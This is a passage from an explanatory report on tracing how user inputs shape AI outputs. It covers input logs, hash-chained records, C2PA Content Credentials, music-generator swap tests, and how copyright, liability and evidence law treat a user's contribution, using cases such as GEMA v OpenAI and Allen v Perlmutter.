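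Many matches are also trivial. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared the outputs of three open models with the models' full training data. When they prompted the models with ordinary sentences, most of the outputs that matched a training document in full were short, such as "Thank you!" At most 0.03 percent of outputs were full matches of 50 tokens or more. With no prompt, the models reproduced much more, mainly software licenses, code and templates.

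Light editing can also hide the true source. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a program breaks long matches into short ones that many files share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

### What an input record has to contain

Text matching only lets us infer what the model read, but an input record, a log made at the time of generation, can show it. The log must contain more than the user's message to be useful for attribution.

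| What to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full context, including files, hidden instructions, search results and earlier messages | Shows what the model read, which can differ from what the user typed |
| The exact model version | A different version may respond differently to the same prompt |
| The settings and random seed | The seed is the number that fixes the random draws, so a rerun can repeat them |
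| The output, with the time | Connects the inputs to a particular text |

Companies often keep this information in several places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use at the time, but those details may be scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails.

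### How hashes and signatures protect a log

Hash functions, which watermarks use to get random-looking numbers, can also turn any file into a short code that changes if even one letter of the file does. A log can use these codes to link its entries in a chain:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and each code hᵢ depends on the current entry and the previous code. If someone alters the third entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow.

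However, anyone who controls the storage could alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain. *AuditWeave* (2026) proposes preventing this by regularly sending the latest code to an independent timestamping service. The company can also digitally sign the record with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record hasn't changed since. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the signature covers the time and hashes of a software tool's input and output, so changing any of these invalidates it.

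A chain of hashes does not make the original entry accurate. If the software left out a hidden instruction, even an intact chain would preserve the omission.

### Signed metadata in files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard called Content Credentials for attaching signed records to files. Each record contains statements about how the file was made and a hash that ties those statements to the file's contents. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how the standard applies to generative AI.

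The record can list the materials that went into the file, called ingredients. One kind is the earlier version that someone opened and edited. Another, labeled "inputTo", covers whatever the AI system received, such as a text prompt, a reference image, the settings or the random seed. The record can also list each editing step, the software used, and whether a person or an AI made the change. In a PDF, it can mark individual paragraphs as AI-generated.

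If the woman made "Plot 14" as a PDF, its credentials could include her draft as the earlier version, her instruction as an input, and a note that AI had rewritten the second stanza. These details would answer many questions about the poem, but only if her software recorded them. C2PA allows programs to leave out which parts were edited, since some cannot track this. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, developers should get the writer's consent before including prompts, which may contain private information, and a publisher may remove details of earlier edits.

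The "inputTo" label means that the system used an ingredient as input, not that the ingredient changed the result. Ingredients such as text prompts usually have no credentials of their own, in which case checking software marks their provenance as unknown. The checks establish that the statements belong to the file, have the right format and have not been tampered with, but not that they are true.

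The European code's requirement for signed metadata doesn't apply to free-form text, which cannot carry it, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). A poem copied from a chat window into an email therefore arrives without any record of how it was made.

### Records of the writing process

Some programs record the writing process. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that logs typing, deletions, pasted text, requests to its AI assistant and when the writer leaves the window. When the writer finishes, the editor can issue a signed certificate with a replay of the session and a breakdown of typed, pasted and AI-assisted text. Grammarly Authorship and Turnitin Clarity offer similar records.

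These logs record the order in which the writer and the model worked, which the finished text cannot show. Having a model polish your draft may produce much the same text as polishing a model's draft yourself. The writer's memory is a poor substitute for a log. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites evidence that people misremember which ideas and text came from them, especially when they and an AI both worked on the piece. It recommends linking each request to the passage it changed, because a single "human" or "AI" label cannot describe a line that a model has proofread, revised and rewritten in turn.

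Writing logs record only what happens inside the program. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can read AI text on another device and type it in by hand. Their software tries to detect an AI agent operating the editor, and in a small test it flagged 17 of 20 agent sessions and none of the 17 human ones. But it would probably not flag a person retyping a chatbot's essay, because a human is still doing the typing.

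### Who holds the records

For a typical chatbot, the user has her drafts and perhaps a copy of the conversation. The application's developer has the hidden instructions, and the company that runs the model has the model's version and settings. A complete record may therefore require several parties to cooperate, and some may have reasons not to, for instance if they expect a court to ask for the logs.

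The European code makes logging optional, so it does little to ensure that anyone keeps these records. Freshfields reports that the first draft required logging "where necessary". The lack of a requirement is a notable gap because, according to PLMJ, the code treats logging as better suited to text than fingerprinting, which identifies content by a compact digital summary.

Companies could give users some protection without storing every record indefinitely. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a company publishes a hash that commits it to a particular model. With each response, it sends the user a code that commits it to the token scores the model computed. The user can later request an audit to check that the company ran the model it advertised. If nobody requests an audit within a set period, the company may delete the stored scores.

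If the prompt was deleted and the log kept only its hash, the woman can show that her draft produces the same hash, provided she still has the draft. Nobody can reconstruct a lost draft from the hash alone. If no log survives, that is not evidence that she supplied nothing, and she can still compare her draft with the poem. A dated copy would show that her draft existed before the poem, but not that the model received it.

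### Testing whether recorded inputs mattered

Even a complete and accurate record shows only what the model received. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined an input record with experiments to test whether the inputs affected the result. They work mainly at Neutune, the South Korean company that built MixAudio, the music generator they tested.

MixAudio creates stems, the separate instrument parts of a song. Users supply only registered recordings, whose sources are known, and cannot type a description. The system logs which recordings it used for each part. A short clip, called the prompt, is meant to set the timbre (the character of the sound) and playing style. An optional mix of other instruments, called the context, is meant to set the harmony and rhythm. The system also receives the musical key and beat positions.

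The researchers built 6,810 test instances, each a section of a song. When an instance had both a prompt and a context, they replaced one with a recording from another song, kept the other and generated the music again. The table shows average similarity to each recording before and after the swap. For timbre, unrelated recordings score about 0.66 and matching ones 0.92. For harmony, the scores are 0.02 and 0.20.

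| What changed | Similarity measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Timbre, to the new prompt | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Prompt | Timbre, to the old prompt | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Prompt | Harmony, to the unchanged context | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Context | Harmony, to the new context | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Context | Harmony, to the old context | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Context | Timbre, to the unchanged prompt | 0.92 | 0.89 |

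Each swap changed one property and left the other nearly unchanged, which is strong evidence that both inputs mattered. However, the researchers changed the key and beat information along with the context, so some of the change in harmony may have come from the key and beat information.

In the same tests on ACE-Step, another music generator, the timbre followed the prompt, but the harmony hardly responded to the context recording. A log of ACE-Step's inputs would correctly list that recording, and someone paying royalties from the log might reward it even though it had contributed almost nothing to the harmony.

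ACE-Step's scores also show why a similarity score needs a baseline. On songs that MixAudio had not seen in training, ACE-Step's output was slightly closer in style to its prompt than MixAudio's was, at 0.53 compared with 0.52. But ACE-Step also scored 0.12 against prompts from unrelated songs, where MixAudio scored 0.00, so more of its similarity was generic. The same check would help with text. If a poem overlaps with strangers' poems about gardens as much as with the woman's draft, the overlap is not evidence that the model used her draft.

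### Reproductions missing from the record

An input record cannot show which music the model reproduces from its training data. To look for such cases, Kim and colleagues searched the training data for matches to 994 generated stems. Four search methods flagged 171 stems, and listeners confirmed 32 as reproductions. For 31 of these, the training data contained a second copy of the recording that the prompt came from, so the right owner was already in the record. The remaining stem reproduced a recording whose owner was not in the record.

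When the researchers regenerated that stem with eight different random seeds, the reproduction appeared every time, but it never appeared without the context recording. The music came from the model's training but needed a particular input to appear, so neither the record of what was supplied nor the training data alone would explain the result.

The true number of reproductions could be higher. Listeners heard only the flagged stems, and the audit left out bass and drums. MixAudio also doesn't generate vocals, whereas other systems have reproduced memorized songs when given lyrics. The three listeners were among the paper's authors, although they did not know which search method had flagged each stem.

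### Swapping details in a text

The same combination of a record and a swap would work for "Plot 14". The log would show that the model received the woman's draft. Someone could then change "gravel" to "ash" in the draft, keep everything else the same, and rerun the model several times. If "ash" replaces "gravel" in the poem and little else changes, her word controls that detail. The company would have to keep the old model version available, because a newer one might treat the draft differently.

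Like the altered dates that Abbas and colleagues used, the swap tests only whether the model follows the supplied text. A model that writes "ash" after the swap might still have written "gravel" without her draft.

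## What copyright and liability law asks about the user's part

If the woman tries to register "Plot 14", or someone sues over a line in it, an official or a judge will have to decide what her part was. Recent cases have raised that question in several forms, each depending on different facts.

| Legal question | What the answer mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Does the user own copyright in the output? | Whether her own expression is recognizable in it, or whether she controlled the expression the model produced |
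| Does the output infringe someone else's copyright? | Whether it reproduces protected expression from that person's work |
| Who is responsible for an infringing output? | Who controlled the copying, and what the provider did to prevent it |
| Is a US provider immune from claims over harmful content? | Whether it helped create what makes the content unlawful |

### Why prompts alone don't make an author

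*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), from the U.S. Copyright Office, is the fullest official answer on authorship in the United States. The Office registers copyrights and advises Congress, but courts can disagree with its reading of the law. The Office concluded that copyright protects a person's original expression even in a work that also contains AI-generated material, but does not cover material if no person had enough control over its expression. It also concluded that prompts alone did not give users that control with the tools generally available in January 2025.

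Copyright protects expression but not ideas. Anyone may write about a father who grew leeks on land that the city later sold, but the woman's own sentences about him are her expression. In the Office's view, prompts mostly convey ideas, and the model determines their expression.

To show how much a prompt leaves open, the U.S. Copyright Office asked an image generator for a cat with glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright holders, includes the result in its *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. The image followed the prompt, but the model supplied the cat's breed, coloring, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe and a human hand.

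HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) also quotes the Office's observation that "identical prompts can generate multiple different outputs". The Office took this as a further sign that users lack control. Its reasoning resembles the measure that Xie and colleagues proposed, which also depends on how much a prompt leaves open.

However, the Office does not treat predictability as control. Some commenters compared prompting to Jackson Pollock's paintings, where chance affects how the paint lands. The Office answered that Pollock carried out the work himself, and that what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". The prompt "Recite the Gettysburg Address" leaves a model almost no choice of words, but it doesn't make the user an author of the speech. Similarly, a user who fixes the random seed can get the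 same picture every time without deciding anything more about how it looks.

Revising a prompt many times does not by itself earn the user copyright either, according to the Copyright Office. The Office applied a 1991 Supreme Court ruling, in a case about telephone directories, that effort alone is not enough. It compared resubmitting prompts until a good result appears to "re-rolling the dice", and it did not accept that choosing the result makes the user its author.

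The Office allowed that its conclusion could change if models come to follow prompts so closely that they no longer fill in what the user left unspecified. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how the tools behaved in early 2025, and better tools could weaken it without any change in the law.

### A drawing that survives in the output

The U.S. Copyright Office treats a user's own work differently from an instruction to the model. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a picture by hand, gave it to an image model with text prompts, and applied to register the resulting image, *Rose Enigma*. According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office found parts of the drawing "clearly perceptible" in the output. Kashtanova disclaimed what the model had added.

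| Perceptible from the drawing | Disclaimed as the model's |
|---|---|
| Outline of the mask | Realistic, three-dimensional nose, lips and rosebuds |
| Position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones | Lighting and shadows in the background |
| Arrangement of the stems and rosebuds | |
| Shape and placement of the four leaves | |

The Office registered the picture with a note limiting the registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that a viewer can clearly perceive and that is "separable from the non-human expression". IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn't Constitute Authorship* (2025) reproduces the note.

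In an earlier registration, the Copyright Office divided the work differently. *Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book with human-written text and AI-generated images. The Office registered the text and the author's selection and arrangement of the images, but not the images themselves.

Neither registration required any information about a model's internals, such as attention scores. For *Rose Enigma*, the Office compared the input drawing with the output, much as alignment software compares a draft with its polished version. It did not need to estimate how much the drawing had changed the result.

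The same test would give the woman different rights in the three versions of "Plot 14":

- If the model polishes her full draft, she can claim the lines of hers that remain recognizable.
- If it writes from her three-sentence summary, she can claim little beyond any of her phrasing that survives, because the story itself is an idea.
- If it writes from the title, she can probably claim nothing, since US copyright does not protect titles.

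Polished lines are harder to divide than the drawing, where the mask's outline is fairly easy to distinguish from the shading the model added. When the model turns "I found one leek coming up through the gravel" into "found a single leek pushing up through the gravel", her expression and the model's edits are in the same sentence. The word "unaltered" in the note suggests a claim to the words the model kept. Counting those words would not settle the matter, because copyright can also protect a distinctive structure or sequence of images, which word matching does not detect.

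The Office's test also doesn't depend on what the model would have produced without the drawing. If the woman's draft includes "for thirty years", the phrase still counts as hers even if a model might have written it unprompted. Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* describes a related argument in *Vedros v. Sterling Group*, a federal case in Pennsylvania in which the photographer Nick Vedros sued over his picture of a dog. Chief Judge Matthew Brann refused to accept that a work should lose its copyright because AI could hypothetically have created something similar.

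### Two challenges to refused registrations

The best-known US lawsuit on AI authorship did not involve a user's contribution, because the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had listed his AI system as the sole author of an image. When the Copyright Office refused to register the image, he sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, and lost in the trial court and on appeal. Futurism's *Slop Protection* quotes the argument against him, that the Copyright Act never defines "author" but several of its provisions show that the word refers to a human.

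The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on March 2, 2026 (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026, *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*). The refusal left the ruling against Thaler in place but set no precedent of its own and did not decide how much a person must contribute.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that issue. Jason Allen says he entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He also edited the picture with other software. The Copyright Office was willing to consider his edits but wanted him to disclaim what Midjourney had generated. He declined, the Office refused registration in 2023, and he sued in federal court in Colorado in 2024.

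Allen's case tests the Office's view that, with current tools, no amount of prompting gives a user enough control to be the author. *Thaler* does not resolve his claim, because Allen names himself as the author. Measuring how far his prompts narrowed the range of possible images might support his argument, but he would still have to show that this narrowing counts as expression.

Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, disputes the popular belief that no AI work can have copyright. He traces that belief largely to three US decisions, *Zarya of the Dawn*, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and *Thaler*, and notes that many AI videos use characters that people first created by traditional methods. Those characters would probably qualify for protection, much as Kashtanova's drawing did.

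### Proving how a work came about

In November 2026, a court in Genoa considered a chat session as evidence of authorship in a dispute over "Italian Brainrot", a cast of AI-generated meme creatures such as a shark in sneakers. A French rights company and two creators, one in Indonesia and one in Brazil, had asked for an urgent order to stop a line of trading cards, figures and sticker albums.

The claimants' main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the lead character. According to The Tokyo Ticker, which cites Italian legal sites and the trade publication PPC Land, the session lasted roughly 14 minutes and contained six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the creator had discarded. The claimants also submitted an unsigned list of characters and a description of the creative process that they could not prove.

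On November 6, the judge refused the order. The session might have some value as circumstantial evidence, but the judge did not consider it an indication of authorship. Under a 2025 amendment, Italian copyright law protects works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work, and the claimants had not shown that they probably met this standard. The decision is provisional, and an unfair competition claim remains for a full trial.

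The evidence seems to have had two weaknesses. Someone had reconstructed the session afterward, so its accuracy was doubtful. Even if it was accurate, six prompts in fifteen minutes did not persuade the judge that the creator had done enough. A signed log made at the time would fix only the first weakness. Coraggio (2026) concludes in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* that creators now have to be able to prove their authorship. In a related US dispute, a French startup that represents several of the creators is fighting the maker of a hit game, as WNYC reports in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*.

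Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompts and settings as creative choices, but they have also rejected claims for lack of proof. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in a picture of a young woman that a user named Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li gave the court his prompts, settings and seed, and showed how changing them altered the picture. The court found that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgment and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70.

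The result was different in 2025, when a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. She could not reproduce the original pictures or supply adequate records of how she had made them. The Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant that year, because the claimant offered only a later simulation of the process instead of the original records.

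Li's demonstration resembles the swap tests on MixAudio, but he used it to show that he had made choices with visible effects. The court did not need to know how much of the picture those choices accounted for. A user of a commercial chatbot usually can't rerun the model this way, so an original log is more important.

### Who is responsible for memorized lyrics

When an output copies someone else's work, the user's part also matters because the provider may argue that the user caused the copying. In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI argued that users were responsible because ChatGPT could not have generated the lyrics without their input.

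Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA on November 11, 2025. Its judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes how GEMA showed that the lyrics came from the models:

1. The training data for the models had included the lyrics.
2. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a particular verse.
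3. ChatGPT did not search the web for its answers.
4. The lawyers compared the answers with the original lyrics.

Source attribution works here without any special method. The prompts did not contain the lyrics and the models had no search results to copy from, so the lyrics must have come from the weights. GEMA's lawyers had also set up some custom versions of the chatbot with instructions calling it an expert who could reproduce lyrics completely. Those instructions may have made recitation more likely, but they contained none of the lyrics.

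The court accepted that comparing an output with the original can prove memorization if the prompt is simple. GEMA did not have to find a separate copy of each song inside the model. The court also mentioned that researchers can look for memorized text using the probabilities a model assigns, but it based its finding on the comparison.

To decide who was responsible, the court asked who controlled the copying. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* quotes the court's reasoning that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics and was responsible for their architecture and for what they had memorized. The court also reasoned that the models "significantly influenced" the outputs and generated their specific content.

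The court made a causal finding but did not determine how much each party contributed. OpenAI was right that the answers would not have existed without a prompt, but they would not have existed without the memorized lyrics either. As in the translation example, a causal test would have given the court no reason to prefer one party over the other, and the court chose between them based on control.

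The court recognized that control can pass to a user who provokes an output. Simple questions don't count as provocation, but cases are harder when a user pastes in a song's first verse and asks for the second, or tries hundreds of prompts designed to defeat a filter. A record of the prompts would help a court decide such cases because it shows what the user did. A score for how much each prompt raised the probability of the lyrics would be less useful, since a simple request for the lyrics could score as high as an elaborate trick.

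The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose related revenue and pay damages in an amount not yet determined. The judgment is not final.

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose AI generates songs. The news report *KI-Urteil* (2026) says the case concerned six hits, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using some music, including "Forever Young", during development. According to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026), GEMA complained that the results were hard to tell from the originals.

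The full Suno decision was not yet public when Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) reported on it. Early accounts suggested that the court had ruled against Suno on training and had held that outputs available in Germany could infringe copyright there. According to those accounts, the important facts were the use of the songs in training, the similarity of the outputs and where people could access them. At the end of July, this ruling and the one against OpenAI could still be challenged on appeal.

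### When the user names the article

In *Like Company v Google*, now before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the disputed text reached the model through a web search. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, one of which had reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's Gemini to summarize that site's article.

According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary contained details that were not in the article, including a 25-meter pool and public criticism. The user's question had already mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake, so a test for overlap between the article and the answer would have found matches that the user had supplied.

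The Hungarian court asked whether a provider reproduces an article when its chatbot displays part of it in response to a user's instruction. The intellectual property guide IP STARS describes the question as whether a provider should be liable for output based on a user's instructions, and notes that some users might deliberately seek a copy of a protected work.

An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before it decides, gave his answer on November 3, 2026. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarizes his tests. A chatbot may repeat an article's facts, but its answer can infringe the publisher's rights if it reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. According to Rijo, the dolphin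 summary does not appear to meet the test.

In the Advocate General's view, the provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures against them. Both conditions concern the provider's conduct across many conversations, and neither requires estimating what the user's instruction contributed to a particular answer. The opinion does not bind the court, which has not yet ruled.

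How the article reached the model did matter. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He presumes that Gemini had retrieved them for its answers. A log of search results could settle whether it had, but a removal test could give a low score to an article that Gemini had retrieved.

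### Prompts in the New York Times case

In the United States, OpenAI has made a version of the "provoked output" argument. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it included examples of GPT-4 continuing Times articles almost word for word. Many of the prompts were opening passages from the same articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and "deceptive prompts" to get such results, and that ordinary people don't use its products this way.

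Both sides' accounts can be partly true. A pasted opening supplies some of the article and makes the next words easier to predict. But a model with no other access to the article can continue it exactly only by using what it learned in training. Comparing the output with the article, excluding the pasted passage, would help measure the copying, but it would not show whether the request was normal use.

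In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled on a service that let customers of the cable company Cablevision record programs on the company's central computers. It held that the customer who chose to record a program made the copy, not the company. The ruling is precedent in the New York federal courts, and OpenAI could compare a prompt to the record button. But Cablevision's customers selected an existing program to copy, while a chatbot user may ask a general question and receive protected text she never requested. The ruling depends on whose deliberate act produced the copy and doesn't divide responsibility by degree.

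Authors have brought related claims, which the court is handling together with the Times case. Piracy Monitor's *OpenAI loses appeal over unlicensed use of fictional works by ChatGPT* quotes Judge Sidney Stein's decision to let the authors' claim about ChatGPT's outputs proceed. At that stage he was deciding whether the outputs could be similar enough to the books to infringe, and he expressed no view on whether fair use might excuse them.

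The parties have also disputed access to 20 million anonymized chats, as IP Helpdesk's *German court rules in favour of music rights management organisation against OpenAI* (2025) reports. These chats could be used to measure how often ordinary prompts produce protected text, which is more relevant to OpenAI's argument than a causal analysis of the newspaper's own examples. According to Sarzana's *Fair use di Stato* (2026), the US government asked the court on September 1, 2026, to find that training on protected texts does not infringe copyright. That filing does not address who is responsible for a response.

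### Section 230 and material contribution

Other harmful outputs raise a different issue in the United States. Suppose the woman asks a model to add a villain to "Plot 14", and the model writes that a real city official took a bribe. If the official sues for defamation, the provider might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

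The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped create. The law defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a user and a company can both qualify. Section 230 also has no effect on intellectual property law, so it could not have helped OpenAI against a copyright claim like GEMA's.

Courts commonly ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The leading case, from 2008, concerned Roommates.com, a website for finding housemates. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for these practices, because the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but did protect it for whatever users chose to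 write in an open comment box.

The test depends on which part of the output is unlawful. The next table applies it to three versions of the bribery example.

| What the user supplied | What the model did | Who contributed the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| A draft that accuses the official | Corrected the spelling | The user |
| The official's name and a request for a villain | Invented the bribe | The model |
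| A statement that people suspected a bribe | Wrote that he took one | Arguably both |

In the first row, a model could polish nearly every sentence without contributing to the accusation. In the second, it could add one false sentence to the user's long draft and contribute the entire accusation. A figure for the whole text would be misleading in both cases. Comparing the prompt with the output would usually be more informative because it shows whether the accusation was already in the prompt.

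Applying Section 230 to AI output relies on inference from cases about older websites. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text, such as poetry, because it goes beyond selecting other people's content. But the court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

The court also decided an early defamation case against OpenAI on other grounds. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist pasted parts of a real lawsuit into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. When he then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link, then produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement.

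The accusation appeared only when the model lacked the document's text, and this contrast shows what the user had supplied. But a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without dividing responsibility between the journalist and the model. It considered ChatGPT's warnings about errors, the fact that the journalist had not believed the accusation, and the lack of evidence that OpenAI was at fault or that Walters was harmed.

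### Where the law does use percentages

Percentages are more common once a court has settled who is liable. In many US states, juries in negligence cases assign each party a percentage of fault, and damages are reduced or divided accordingly. Juries can consider how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the harm, so causal evidence could affect the percentages. But they also consider how careless each party was, so a user whose innocent question triggered a harmful answer might bear no fault.

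Copyright law can also divide an infringer's profits. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures*, a film studio had copied a play, but much of the film's success came from its stars and production. In 1940, the Supreme Court approved an award of one fifth of the net profits to the playwrights, requiring only that the division be a reasonable approximation. If a company sold a product containing memorized lyrics, a court might similarly have to estimate the lyrics' share of the revenue, rather than their share of the text.

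Ownership seldom depends on measured contributions either. In the United States, joint authors own equal shares of a work unless they agree otherwise, even if one wrote far more of it. The model can't be a joint author because it isn't human. If the woman's lines are perceptible in "Plot 14", she owns the copyright in those lines, and under the Copyright Office's approach nobody owns the purely AI-generated parts.

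## Whether attribution results would stand as evidence

Suppose a magazine prints "Plot 14" without permission. The woman sues, and the magazine replies that she has no copyright because a model wrote the poem. Her expert uses software that attributes 80 percent of the text to her draft. In a US federal court, the judge decides whether the jury may hear that figure.

### What a US court asks of an expert

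Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony. Under the United States Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side offering the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact.
2. The testimony rests on enough facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
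4. The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

To assess reliability, courts often use five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. No single factor is decisive.

| Daubert factor | How attribution methods fare |
|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers have tested them, but often on tasks unlike the disputed one |
| Peer review and publication | Published research covers every kind of method |
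| Error rate | Known for some narrow claims, but not for a user's overall share |
| Standards for using the method | Few exist for choices such as how to divide a prompt |
| General acceptance among specialists | Weak for dividing credit between user and model |

The lack of standards matters because an expert's choices can determine the result. In the earlier gradient example, changing the baseline changed the share of a stanza attributed to the prompt by a factor of four. Acceptance is weak partly because developers warn against some of the uses a litigant would want. The OLMoTrace paper, for instance, says that the tool's matches do not show what caused an output.

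Some state courts use the older Frye test, which depends on whether the relevant field generally accepts a method. In *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Singh and Devi (2026) doubt that forensic AI has a single professional consensus.

Under Rule 702, the "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the method, so the expert does not have to prove the conclusion correct before testifying. But a method that makes a conclusion only slightly more likely than not may still be unreliable. The best removal method in Trinh and colleagues' test beat guessing by only two percentage points, so it would be hard to call reliable.

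The official notes to the rule also require testimony to fit the facts of the case, and they let judges reject an opinion when the gap between data and conclusion is too wide. The woman's 80 percent has this problem even if the software calculated it perfectly. It measures how much her draft helped a model predict the poem, while the Copyright Office asks whether the result contains her own expression. Comparing her draft with the poem would fit that question better.

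An expert must also avoid overstating the result. The rules committee's reporter writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that claims such as a "zero rate of error" are impermissible under the note to the latest amendment.

A court could still admit attribution results. According to the notes to the 2000 amendment, courts rarely reject expert testimony, and cross-examination is the usual answer to shaky evidence. The notes also allow an expert to explain general principles without applying them to the case, which may be where attribution research is most useful. For example, an expert could explain that a model's recitation of a famous speech carries almost no watermark, so a passage without a watermark isn't necessarily human writing.

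### Authenticating a draft or a chat log

The woman would also have to authenticate her draft and any log of her conversation with the model. Rule 901 (United States Code, *Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011) requires enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what she says it is, which is much easier to meet than Rule 702's reliability requirement.

A user could testify that the printout shows her conversation, or point to details in it that few other people knew. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 also accepts evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result, and its notes give X-rays and computers as examples. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this provision confuses authentication with reliability.

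A related provision, Rule 902(13), lets a party authenticate a computer record with a certificate instead of a live witness. But Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a certificate does not establish that the information is reliable. If a provider certified its log of the woman's session, the magazine could still argue that the software had omitted a hidden instruction.

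The magazine might instead claim that the log is a fake. The committee has drafted a rule for such claims but has not proposed adopting it. The challenger would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. As worded, the draft would not cover a log that someone had altered by hand.

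A general warning that logs are easy to fake would probably not be enough even now. In a 2019 case, a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected it to the messages in dispute.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when someone without expertise presents the software's answer, such as a witness who runs a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the same reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence.

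The public could comment from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Others disagreed about whether a rule was needed yet, or whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert.

On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the proposal but decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rules on AI evidence and fabrication were needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

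The revised draft covers a "product of artificial intelligence" that would count as expert testimony if a person presented it. The side offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The side offering the evidence would also have to notify its opponent in advance.

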